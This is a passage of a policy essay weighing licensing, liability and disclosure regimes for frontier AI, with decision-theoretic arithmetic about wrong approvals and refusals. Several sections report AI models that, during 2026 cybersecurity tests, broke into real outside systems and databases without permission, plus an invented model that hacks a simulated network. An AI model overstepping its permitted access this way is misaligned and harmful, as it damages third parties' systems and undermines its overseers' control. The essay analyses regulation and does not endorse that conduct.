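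The moral argument also gives little guidance on how much proof a company owes. People impose small risks on one another all the time, by driving for instance, and nobody has to show a regulator that a particular trip is safe. Supporters can answer that drivers need licences and that a car can't kill a million people. That answer is right, but it depends on the size of the risk, which experts dispute. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from the next model at one in a billion could accept the whole moral argument and still ask for almost no proof.

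### The argument from international law

Legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which is familiar from environmental law. Under this principle, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone preventive measures when an activity could do serious and irreversible damage. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law and now covers threats to human existence. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

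The argument does not depend on disaster being likely. Druzin and colleagues point out that most experts who warn about extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out. In a 2022 survey, more than a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

However, a duty to regulate doesn't necessarily require governments to make developers prove safety. The principle, as Druzin and colleagues define it, requires governments to act without waiting for certainty but doesn't specify who must supply the evidence. A state could therefore satisfy it with compulsory testing, strict liability or a ban on a few dangerous uses.

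Supporters who want the further step can cite a dissent by Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. In 1995 New Zealand asked the court to take up French nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and the court dismissed the request. Weeramantry reasoned that a country complaining of irreversible damage may struggle to prove it, since the country responsible holds much of the information, and that the precautionary principle had developed to address this difficulty. On that reasoning, France had to show that its tests would do no harm.

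It was only a dissent, though. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the court said that a precautionary approach might be relevant but that it did not reverse the burden of proof. International law gives supporters of AI licensing a respectable argument for government action, but the moral argument better supports their specific demand that developers prove safety before release.

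### A certificate for a model

*Certified Safe* gives the most detailed account of what supporters would build, an aircraft-style certification scheme run by a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. The agency would certify models, and other rules would cover the products that other companies build on them. Each phase of development would end at a gate, where development stops until the agency approves the next step.

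Suppose a company plans a new model called Alder. (The company, the model and its test results are invented; the rules are those of the scheme.)

A model enters the process at the first gate if its developer plans to train it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that no existing model had crossed when the scheme appeared in 2024. Alder's developer reports that it plans to use three times that amount. Even if the planned amount had been slightly below the threshold, the agency could have taken the model on, particularly if its design was unusual. At this stage, the company and the agency also discuss informally which features they expect can be shown to be safe, because dropping a feature is cheaper before training than after.

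Next the company applies for a training authorisation. A board of agency officials and independent experts reviews the application, which has five parts:

- the model's design, its training data and where the company means to deploy it
- a timetable for training and the computation each stage will use
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at a series of checkpoints, when the company saves an unfinished version and tests it
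- safety measures to use during training, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected
- proof that the data centres can resist the kind of thief the model is likely to attract

The forecasts determine how strict everything else must be. Alder's developer predicts that halfway through training the model will solve between 40 and 50 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. The developer has some reason to be honest, because if it forecasts too high, it will have to pay for precautions it doesn't need, and if it forecasts too low, the agency may interrupt training.

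Halfway through training, Alder solves 70 per cent of the exercises. The company must revise its later forecasts. Because the new ones are much higher, it must also strengthen its safety measures and security before continuing. The board could end the training if it would not have authorised the run on the new forecasts. The scheme's example is a model that matches the best in the world after a third of its training and is still improving quickly.

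Meanwhile the agency lists the requirements that Alder must meet before release, and the company plans an experiment for each. Such lists can be precise, as they are in aircraft certification. After take-off, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from a height of 400 feet, and each emergency light must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add special conditions for novel designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Alder's list might include a limit on how often it gives harmful answers, and a special condition about hacking because of its surprising results during training. Doing this work while the model trains saves time, because a training run lasts several months anyway.

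*Certified Safe* does not supply the list, and says an adequate one would probably be longer than the report itself. This is a large gap, because regulators would have to set some requirements for AI accidents that have never happened. Engineers know a good deal about how aeroplanes fail, often because aeroplanes have failed that way before. A regulator can write a rule for emergency lighting because it knows what passengers need after a crash. One of the deepest disagreements over licensing is whether developers could ever show that a model meets requirements written without that kind of experience.

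After training, the company runs the experiments. It must try hard to bring out the model's worst behaviour, using any tool or trick available to users, and must run dangerous tests in an isolated environment. Agency staff watch some experiments and repeat a sample of others, preferably without telling the company in advance which ones. They have full access to the model and develop their own private tests over time. If no single experiment can show whether a requirement is met, the company combines its evidence into a written argument, similar to a small safety case.

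Alder meets every requirement except the one on hacking. Even with its safeguards on, testers can get it to break into a simulated company network. The company can offer more evidence, retrain the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask permission to release it more narrowly. It chooses to offer Alder only to security firms it has vetted.

The agency then issues a deployment card, which says who may use the model and under what conditions. Any deployment outside those conditions is illegal. The card can also require the company to monitor use and keep a way to shut the model down. A second document sets out the company's continuing duties to report harmful incidents, admit inspectors and retest the model as people develop better ways to use it. A year later, new software lets Alder work through much longer attacks, and the agency suspends the certificate until the company repeats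 the hacking tests.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, the company could have handed Alder over for testing, watched it break into the network and still released it to everyone. The failure matters under the certification scheme because the company must prove safety throughout, and a lack of response from the agency never counts as permission. But a slow agency could delay a safe model at any of the gates, as the FDA did with generic drugs.

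### Why license training as well as release?

Many supporters want to require approval before training as well as before release, because a model can be stolen or misused inside the company before it is released.

Theft is the clearest case. A finished model amounts to a single computer file, and a thief who copies it gets the model without spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train it. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research which found that developers' security was inadequate and that even large investments might not keep out the most capable states.

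A company could also copy Alder on the day training ended and put it to work for its own engineers. The temptation would be strongest when the model was most valuable, for example because it could speed up the development of its successor. A law could address this danger without a training licence by requiring approval before the first internal use. The certification scheme takes this approach, treating internal use as a form of deployment. Oversight of training would still help, because the agency would at least know that Alder existed.

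Testing became the most topical concern in 2026, when models from several developers entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests exposed those systems to some of the danger they were meant to measure. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported that Hinton and Bengio joined some 400 scientists that October in a letter calling for an international AI regulator, after a run of high-profile cybersecurity incidents. The letter also urged that AI breaches be made public.

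These incidents expose a weakness in licensing release alone. Such a licence would make developers run more tests of dangerous abilities on models that nobody has yet shown to be safe, but it would not control how they ran those tests. It is less clear that requiring permission before training would have helped, because an application can describe a well-isolated test environment that someone later sets up badly. Inspectors who checked the isolation just before the tests began would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake. The incidents make a good case for regulating what happens before release, but a weaker one for letting a regulator veto training.

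### Judging a model that nobody has seen

Opponents of a training licence fairly object that the regulator would be judging a model that does not yet exist. Developers can predict a model's general performance from the computation and data that go into it, but general performance is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the available methods may not reveal abilities that emerge suddenly. The board could not have known that Alder would be so good at hacking.

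Supporters can answer much of this objection by changing what the developer has to prove. Before training, the developer would need to show that it can keep the model secure, that it will notice if the forecasts are wrong, and that it will stop if they are. An inspector can check most of this without seeing the model. The checkpoints then replace one uninformed decision with several better-informed ones, much as the phases of drug trials do.

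That answer works best for models that resemble their predecessors. The scheme lets developers of particularly novel models forecast wide ranges, which is realistic, but it means that forecasts restrain developers least when the model is hardest to understand. If Alder had used a new design and its developer had forecast a score between 20 and 80 per cent, the result of 70 would have raised no alarm. The agency could refuse to authorise a run with such a wide forecast, but it would then be blocking research because the result was uncertain, and people often do research to resolve such uncertainty. Or it could allow the run and demand the security appropriate to the top of the range. This is more sensible, although it would make unusual designs more expensive to try, especially for a new company with no record of accurate forecasts.

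*Certified Safe* leaves room for a compromise in which the agency starts by licensing release and adds the training gate later, when models become more attractive to thieves. A new regulator would then not have to make its hardest judgments while it is still hiring. But someone would have to decide when to add the gate, and they may not be able to recognise the first model worth stealing until it has finished training.

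## The case for allowing release and acting on harm afterwards

Opponents of licensing think people should be free to build and release a new technology unless someone can make a strong case that it will do serious harm, and that the law should deal with most problems as they appear. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, popularised this view in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. In 2023 he and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, used it in an essay to argue against AI licences and the idea of an FDA for algorithms.

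The main argument is that neither officials nor inventors can foresee most of what people will do with a new technology, although an official reviewing it can imagine some of the ways it might go wrong. If the first web browsers had needed a licence, a cautious reviewer would have weighed predictable harms, such as fraud and pornography, against benefits that nobody had thought of yet, such as Wikipedia.

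Supporters of allowing release usually point to the growth of online commerce. In 1997 the Clinton administration decided that private companies should lead that growth and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on it, and American companies went on to dominate the industry. But in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues that lawmakers let digital companies invade people's privacy and crush competitors, and that this failure should be a warning about AI. The two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about whether rules strict enough to prevent the harm would also have prevented much of the good.

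Opponents of licensing can also cite a false alarm about biology as a precedent. Guha and colleagues recount that the announcement of a synthetic life form in 2010 led to a congressional hearing and to fears that amateurs would make deadly viruses at home. A later study by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The parallel has weakened since Guha and colleagues drew it, because AI models have now broken into real companies' systems.

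Existing laws still apply to AI under permissionless innovation. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and a company that uses AI to defraud or discriminate is as guilty as one that does so without it. Thierer's rule also makes an exception for serious harm, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a release. That works well when mistakes are easy to correct, but when they are irreversible, people outside the company would have to make the case in time, even though the company holds most of the evidence.

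### Rules for uses rather than models

Many opponents of licensing want new rules on how people use AI. The same model can draft a wedding speech, read an X-ray and write a fraudulent email. Those uses carry very different risks, and opponents argue that the agencies that already oversee hospitals and banks understand them better than a new AI agency would. IBM took this position at the 2023 Senate hearing.

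It is also easier to write a test for a specific use of AI than for a general-purpose model. Guha and colleagues give the example of crash tests, which imitate the collisions that happen on real roads. A general-purpose model has no particular task, so a regulator that tries to approve it in advance doesn't know which situations to test. The problem becomes more manageable once a company builds AI into a medical device, and the FDA had approved 950 such devices by August 2024. Regulating uses can therefore still involve a lot of approval in advance.

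Wheeler's objection to licences comes from his experience running the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, for uses from television stations to amateur radio. Officials once expected broadcast licences to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. But the industry succeeded in weakening or removing many of the licence conditions, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. He expects AI licences to enrich established companies in the same way, and thinks freely available models would make the licences easy to evade.

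Wheeler's alternative is to set standards for the effects of AI and apply them to everyone. If a rule is important enough to be a condition of a licence, he argues, it should also bind developers too small to need one. He gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that emitted a weak radio signal. The FCC's standards covered the signal's effects and left the toy's design to the manufacturer.

However, Wheeler does not want governments to wait for harm. He calls for a new federal agency with the expertise to oversee these standards and the power to enforce them, and he describes Altman's proposal as two-thirds of the right idea. The Elmo example does not support waiting either, since FCC rules require manufacturers to show that such devices comply before selling them. A government can also use both general standards and licences. American law forbids all drug companies to lie about their products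 and also requires approval for each new drug.

Deliberate misuse is harder to address by regulating uses, because terrorists don't report how they use a model. Guha and colleagues reply that making a biological weapon takes a laboratory and materials as well as instructions, so governments could control access to the laboratories and materials instead. They found that Wikipedia offered pointers much like the ones students had obtained from chatbots in a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They also cite a small specialised model that a licence for frontier models would not have covered. It took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules it rated as toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

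The comparison with Wikipedia was fair for the chatbots of 2023, but it has little bearing on today's models. The argument also fits biology better than hacking. Someone who wants to make a virus has to get supplies, and a supplier can check the order, but a model that breaks into a computer network needs nothing that a supplier could refuse to sell. The 2026 break-ins happened during developers' own tests, so there was no harmful use to regulate.

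### What officials can learn without a licence

Guha and colleagues ask whether any given AI rule would reduce the harm that prompted it, and whether anyone could administer it. They call a failure to reduce that harm regulatory mismatch. An example would be a rule that required licences for chatbots but left dangerous laboratories unsupervised. A rule can also achieve one aim while undermining another, which they call value conflict. For instance, strict privacy rules can prevent a company from collecting the personal data it needs to check a model for bias.

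They find serious problems with all four tools they examine. Disclosure helps only if officials can tell whether the information is true, and some of what lawmakers want may be impossible to supply, such as a reliable hidden mark in AI-written text. Registers are simpler, but officials still have to check the entries. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55 per cent broke federal reporting rules. Penalties could run to thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. A broad AI register could also overwhelm its staff, since one website, Hugging Face, already hosted more than 120,000 models.

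Licensing requires officials to do all this and then decide whether to license the model. They must also decide when an update changes a model so much that it needs a new licence. Developers update their models often, sometimes to remove a danger, and a strict rule would delay those fixes. The FDA has begun to let makers of medical devices obtain approval in advance for a planned set of changes. This approach is promising, but a tool that reads X-rays changes more predictably than a general-purpose model does.

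Guha and colleagues think audits can be effective but are expensive. No federal agency was well placed to conduct them, and private auditors may not be independent of the companies they examine.

The Stanford HAI brief recommends starting with incident reports and private audits that the government oversees. The FDA already requires device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and it looks for patterns in the reports. The brief argues that a similar system for AI, together with audits, would let the government learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically increasing its capacity.

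One of the main weaknesses of the licensing proposals is that regulators would have to write safety requirements without experience of AI accidents. Allowing release and acting on harm afterwards is a good answer to this, because incident reports would supply some of that experience, particularly if they covered near misses. But officials would learn only from things that had already gone wrong. That is tolerable when failures are small and frequent, but a catastrophe might be the first failure reported, unless smaller ones of the same kind had come before it.

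Guha and colleagues do not rule out licensing. They suggest that a government considering it should first run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, so that both learn what to test. They therefore disagree with supporters of licensing partly about what should come first and how much time there is.

### How liability deters, and where it fails

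A policy of acting after harm occurs has to give companies a reason to be careful before release, and the threat of lawsuits is supposed to do that. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid, and officials don't need to know what those precautions are.

The victim bears the burden of proof under both negligence and strict liability. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove carelessness but must still prove that the company's product or activity caused the harm.

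In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. He argued that liability works better when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and that it saves money because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. All four considerations apply to frontier AI to some extent, which makes it difficult to choose between the two approaches.

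Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Six more months of testing would cost its developer $1 billion and reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent. The expected harm would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, so society would gain $4 billion from tests that cost $1 billion.

A developer with only $20 billion to lose would go bankrupt if the disaster happened, and the victims would bear the other $480 billion. The tests would reduce the developer's own expected loss from $200 million to $40 million. Since they cost $1 billion and would save it only $160 million, it would release the model without them. With these numbers, a developer saves money by testing only if it has more than $125 billion to lose.

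The largest developers have much more than that. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A disaster would destroy much of that value before it could reach the victims, but the owners would still lose it, and the prospect of that loss deters them. So limited assets are less of a problem for the leading companies than critics of liability often suggest. They remain a problem for smaller developers, and for every developer if the harm could reach many trillions of dollars.

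Liability also fails when nobody can trace the cause. If a court would connect the harm to the developer only half the time, the developer in the example would need to have $250 billion to lose before the tests were worth the money. With AI, the chance of making that connection could be even lower. Someone who falls ill from an engineered virus has no way to know whether a model helped design it, or which one. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with the model's developer. Even when the facts are clear, courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a criminal's deliberate act.

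Some victims cannot sue, or have no reason to. If a million people each lose $20, most will not sue. A business may never discover that someone copied its files, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working courts. Marcus also warned the Senate that a lawsuit can take a decade, long enough for several generations of AI models.

Lawmakers could fix some of the weaknesses of liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a model does limited harm but could easily have done far more, so that companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Governments could also require developers to carry insurance. If developers could not release a model without it, they would have to persuade an insurer that the risk was acceptable, and an insurer with billions at stake would want to examine the model first. Strict enough insurance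 rules would therefore bring back much of what opponents dislike about licensing, with a private company in place of the regulator.

### The state disclosure laws

State AI bills in the United States began to focus more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over California's SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That bill would have imposed stricter safety duties on developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

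SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. As passed, the law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing such risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

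Developers must supply evidence, but they don't have to persuade anyone with it. A company could comply with the law by publishing a framework that accepts a high level of risk and releasing a model that meets it. If the attorney general thinks a company has lied or broken its own framework, the state has to prove it, and if the state does nothing, the release goes ahead.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. A company under pressure from a competitor could quietly abandon a voluntary promise, but it now risks a fine if it ignores its published framework. Some opponents of regulation think even this goes too far. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy compliance costs and says that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers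 might use.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same approach. Neither makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

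### California's first year

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put this into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It presents SB 53 as a way for governments to avoid the risk of either entrenching bad rules by acting too early or leaving people unprotected while waiting for evidence.

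A year after SB 53 passed, California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents, according to *Trust but Verify*. The state also had to settle basic matters such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Meanwhile, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. SB 53 did not prevent those incidents, but it had not given any official the power to do so.

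California then began to move beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Opponents of licensing can fairly describe this as an example of their approach, since the state gathered evidence first and tightened its rules in response. Supporters can answer that the state got this evidence only after a series of break-ins.

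The state's lawyers also tried the other half of the opponents' proposal, acting on harm after it occurs. In August 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. His central allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

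The lawsuit shows some advantages of acting afterwards. It concerns testing, which a licence for public release would not have covered. Bonta's public nuisance claim also lets the state act for the public as a whole, without each victim having to go to court. He sued about three months after announcing the investigation, although a judgment could take years.

But California has to prove its case, and OpenAI holds much of the evidence. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigators. A defendant often gains a good deal by withholding evidence, whereas an applicant for a licence gains nothing, because the regulator can refuse the application.

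### The White House Accord

The federal government responded to the same incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of control that each company promised to establish:

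1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements for now, and that Trump told reporters AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

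The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the board committees only aim to meet by that date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

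The accord does not require companies to prove anything to the government. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are operating as the company intended, not whether the model is safe enough to release. A company could release a model after a bad audit result without breaking any law that the accord created. Guha and colleagues recommended private audits only if the government oversaw them, because they doubted that auditors would otherwise be independent. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board.

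## Is a wrong approval so much worse than a wrong refusal?

The White House accord and the state disclosure laws let a company release a model that nobody has shown to be safe, while a strict licensing law would not. Lawmakers choosing between these defaults are choosing whether to risk wrong approvals, which allow the release of models that turn out to be unsafe, or wrong refusals, which block or delay models that would have been safe. Supporters of licensing usually assume that a wrong approval is much worse, but simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much worse it has to be for licensing to be the better choice.

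### The highest risk worth taking

Let p be the chance that a model is unsafe, H the loss from a wrong approval and B the loss from a wrong refusal, which is mainly the benefits people miss. If the regulator allows the release, the expected loss is p × H. If it refuses, the model would have been safe with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × B. Release is better when

p × H < (1 − p) × B,

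which rearranges to

p < B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the highest risk at which release still makes sense. It depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If H is 99 times B, the limit is 1 per cent.

H is the average harm from approving an unsafe model, including the cases where little or nothing happens. Suppose such a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, and otherwise does no harm. H is then 1,000 deaths. If refusing a safe model would delay a medical advance and lead to ten deaths, H is 100 times B and the limit is just under 1 per cent. If the delay would lead to 1,000 deaths, the limit is 50 per cent. People who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore disagree about releasing it because they expect different benefits from it.

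Suppose there are 1,000 models, each with a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, and H is 99 times B. Since 2 per cent is above the limit, the regulator should refuse them all unless it learns more. On average, 20 are unsafe and 980 are safe. Suppose 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones would pass a certain test. Then 882 safe models and 4 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes has a 4 in 886 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.45 per cent, so the regulator should approve it. Of the 114 that fail, 16 are unsafe, or 14 per cent, so the regulator should refuse those.

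This test lets through 4 unsafe models and blocks 98 safe ones, but it is still much better than no test. Refusing all 1,000 models would cause a loss of 980 times B, and releasing them all would cause a loss of 1,980 times B. Following the test causes a loss of 494 times B, about half the loss from refusing everything.

Suppose the test is worse, and 80 per cent of unsafe models pass it. A model that passes then still has a 1.8 per cent chance of being unsafe, which is above the limit, so the regulator should refuse the model whether or not it passes. A developer could meet every legal requirement and never get approval, which makes the licence a ban in practice. With these losses, and a test that 90 per cent of safe models pass, a pass can justify release only if fewer than about 45 per cent of unsafe models also pass. Experts dispute whether today's tests are that good.

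A good test also makes the default less important. Suppose the models had only a 0.5 per cent chance of being unsafe, so the regulator should allow release without further evidence. With the better of the two tests, it should still approve a model that passes and refuse one that fails, as before, because a failure would raise the risk to 3.9 per cent. The default therefore matters most when tests are weak or nobody has run them. It also affects whether a developer has any reason to run them.

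The table applies the rule to a model with a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, before and after it passes the better test.

| Loss from a wrong approval | Highest acceptable risk | Before the test (2%) | After a pass (0.45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a wrong refusal | 50% | Release | Release |
| 9 times a wrong refusal | 10% | Release | Release |
| 99 times a wrong refusal | 1% | Refuse | Release |
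| 999 times a wrong refusal | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse |

Refusing the untested model is the better choice only if a wrong approval is at least 49 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the model passes the test, refusing it is better only above about 220 times. Supporters of licensing therefore have to show not just that a wrong approval is worse, but that it is at least 49 times as bad for a model like this one.

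### If nobody can put a number on the risk

The obvious objection is that a regulator would have to invent p. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators usually know what can go wrong. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, for example, and a trial with thousands of patients gives a usable estimate of how often it happens. With AI, experts may be able to list the dangers but not estimate their probabilities, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. The list may also be incomplete, just as banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

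Some supporters of reversing the burden of proof therefore use arguments that don't need a figure for p. The best known is the precautionary principle, which Druzin and colleagues define in a way that leaves open who must supply the evidence. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) put the burden on whoever proposes an action that might severely harm the public as a whole, and they require scientific near-certainty that the action is safe.

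They confine this to what they call ruin, an irreversible loss such as human extinction. They think ordinary risk management is enough for harm that stays local. They do not apply the principle to nuclear energy, whose dangers they consider limited and fairly well understood. There was also a precautionary case against cigarettes before the evidence was conclusive, but in their view it was one consideration to balance against others.

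Their argument has four premises. First, the harm must be able to spread through a connected system. They think experts can often tell whether it could spread without knowing exactly what would go wrong. A flaw in an AI model would meet this condition if the same model ran on millions of computers. Second, the harm must be irreversible. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. In the formula, an infinite H lowers the highest acceptable risk to zero.

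The third premise is that people will take the risk repeatedly. Taking a one in ten thousand chance of ruin may look reasonable once, but someone who does it about 6,900 times has only a one in two chance of surviving. Similarly, if a regulator approved 100 models that each had the worked example's 0.45 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be about 36 per cent. Accepting that chance would be reckless if one unsafe model could cause ruin, but may be acceptable if society can recover from the damage.

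The last premise is that evidence comes too late. People usually learn from a disaster and prepare for the next one, but they can't do that after ruin. For the same reason, Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that a technology must be safe because nothing terrible has happened yet.

The premise about repeated risks holds only if the danger does not shrink quickly. If the first release carried a one in ten thousand chance of ruin and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total could never exceed two in ten thousand. Developers learn from each release, which should reduce the risk, but the next model is usually more capable, which may increase it. It is therefore unclear whether the risk falls fast enough to keep the total low.

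The demand for near-certainty is also a problem for anyone who wants a licence rather than a ban. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops even though farmers had already grown them for nearly two decades. If that wasn't enough evidence, it is hard to imagine an AI developer meeting the same standard with a few months of tests.

### Refusal has risks too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the classic objection that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. A regulator that refuses a model might prevent a cyberattack but delay a vaccine. The principle seems clear only if the regulator considers the cyberattack and ignores the vaccine delay.

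Taleb and colleagues have a good reply, since their principle covers only ruin. Losing a vaccine is terrible for those who needed it, but humanity recovers. They can also answer the complaint that everything has some tiny chance of ending the world. They treat normal risks from natural variation as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of such variations over three billion years, but new AI models have no such record.

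Sunstein accepts much of this narrower view. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he agrees that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposes a limited Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, along with close attention to costs and benefits. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review of that book, agrees with much of his criticism but argues that his proposals do not solve the problems of weighing costs against benefits.

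The two camps therefore disagree less about AI than their language suggests. Either could support a licence limited to catastrophic threats, like the one four senators outlined in 2024. They disagree about whether to weigh the benefits of a release against a small chance of ruin, as Sunstein would, or to reject that chance whatever the benefits, as Taleb and colleagues would.

The argument that a wrong approval is infinitely worse than a wrong refusal fails if refusal could also lead to ruin. Suppose a regulator blocks a careful company's model and a careless rival then builds a more dangerous one. If both options carry some chance of an infinite loss, both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't rank them. The regulator could sensibly choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin, but it would then have to judge which chance is smaller, and the argument was supposed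 to make such judgments unnecessary.

### Maximin

Maximin is a simpler rule for choosing without probabilities. The regulator picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of release is a catastrophe and the worst outcome of refusal is the loss of a useful product, the regulator should refuse.

The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in his work on justice, thought it suited only unusual situations in which the person choosing has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

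The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin would be absurd in ordinary life. Someone in New York choosing between a dull job nearby and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one, because the flight to Chicago might crash. Defenders of maximin can reply that this example does not meet Rawls's conditions, because people have a good idea of how rarely airliners crash and care a lot about having a better job.

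AI fits the conditions only partly. The probabilities are uncertain enough and the worst outcome is bad enough. But people probably care a lot about what they would gain from a more capable model, particularly if they have a disease that it might help to cure. Maximin also assumes that refusal guarantees a tolerable minimum. If refusal can also end in catastrophe, because of a careless rival or a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop, the two worst outcomes are equally bad and the rule gives no guidance.

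Someone can always imagine how approving or refusing a model could lead to catastrophe, so the comparison depends heavily on which scenarios the regulator takes seriously. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the most restrictive response only because a tester can imagine the end of the world. They add that anyone who considers the worst scenario must also consider how people would respond to it. A dangerous model on a company's own servers is less alarming if the company can notice the problem and switch the model off.

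Maximin also fits poorly with licensing, because an argument for requiring evidence has to allow the evidence to change the decision. Passing a test makes a catastrophe less likely, but still possible. A regulator that strictly followed maximin would therefore refuse a model even after perfect test results, just as it would before any tests.

### The value of waiting

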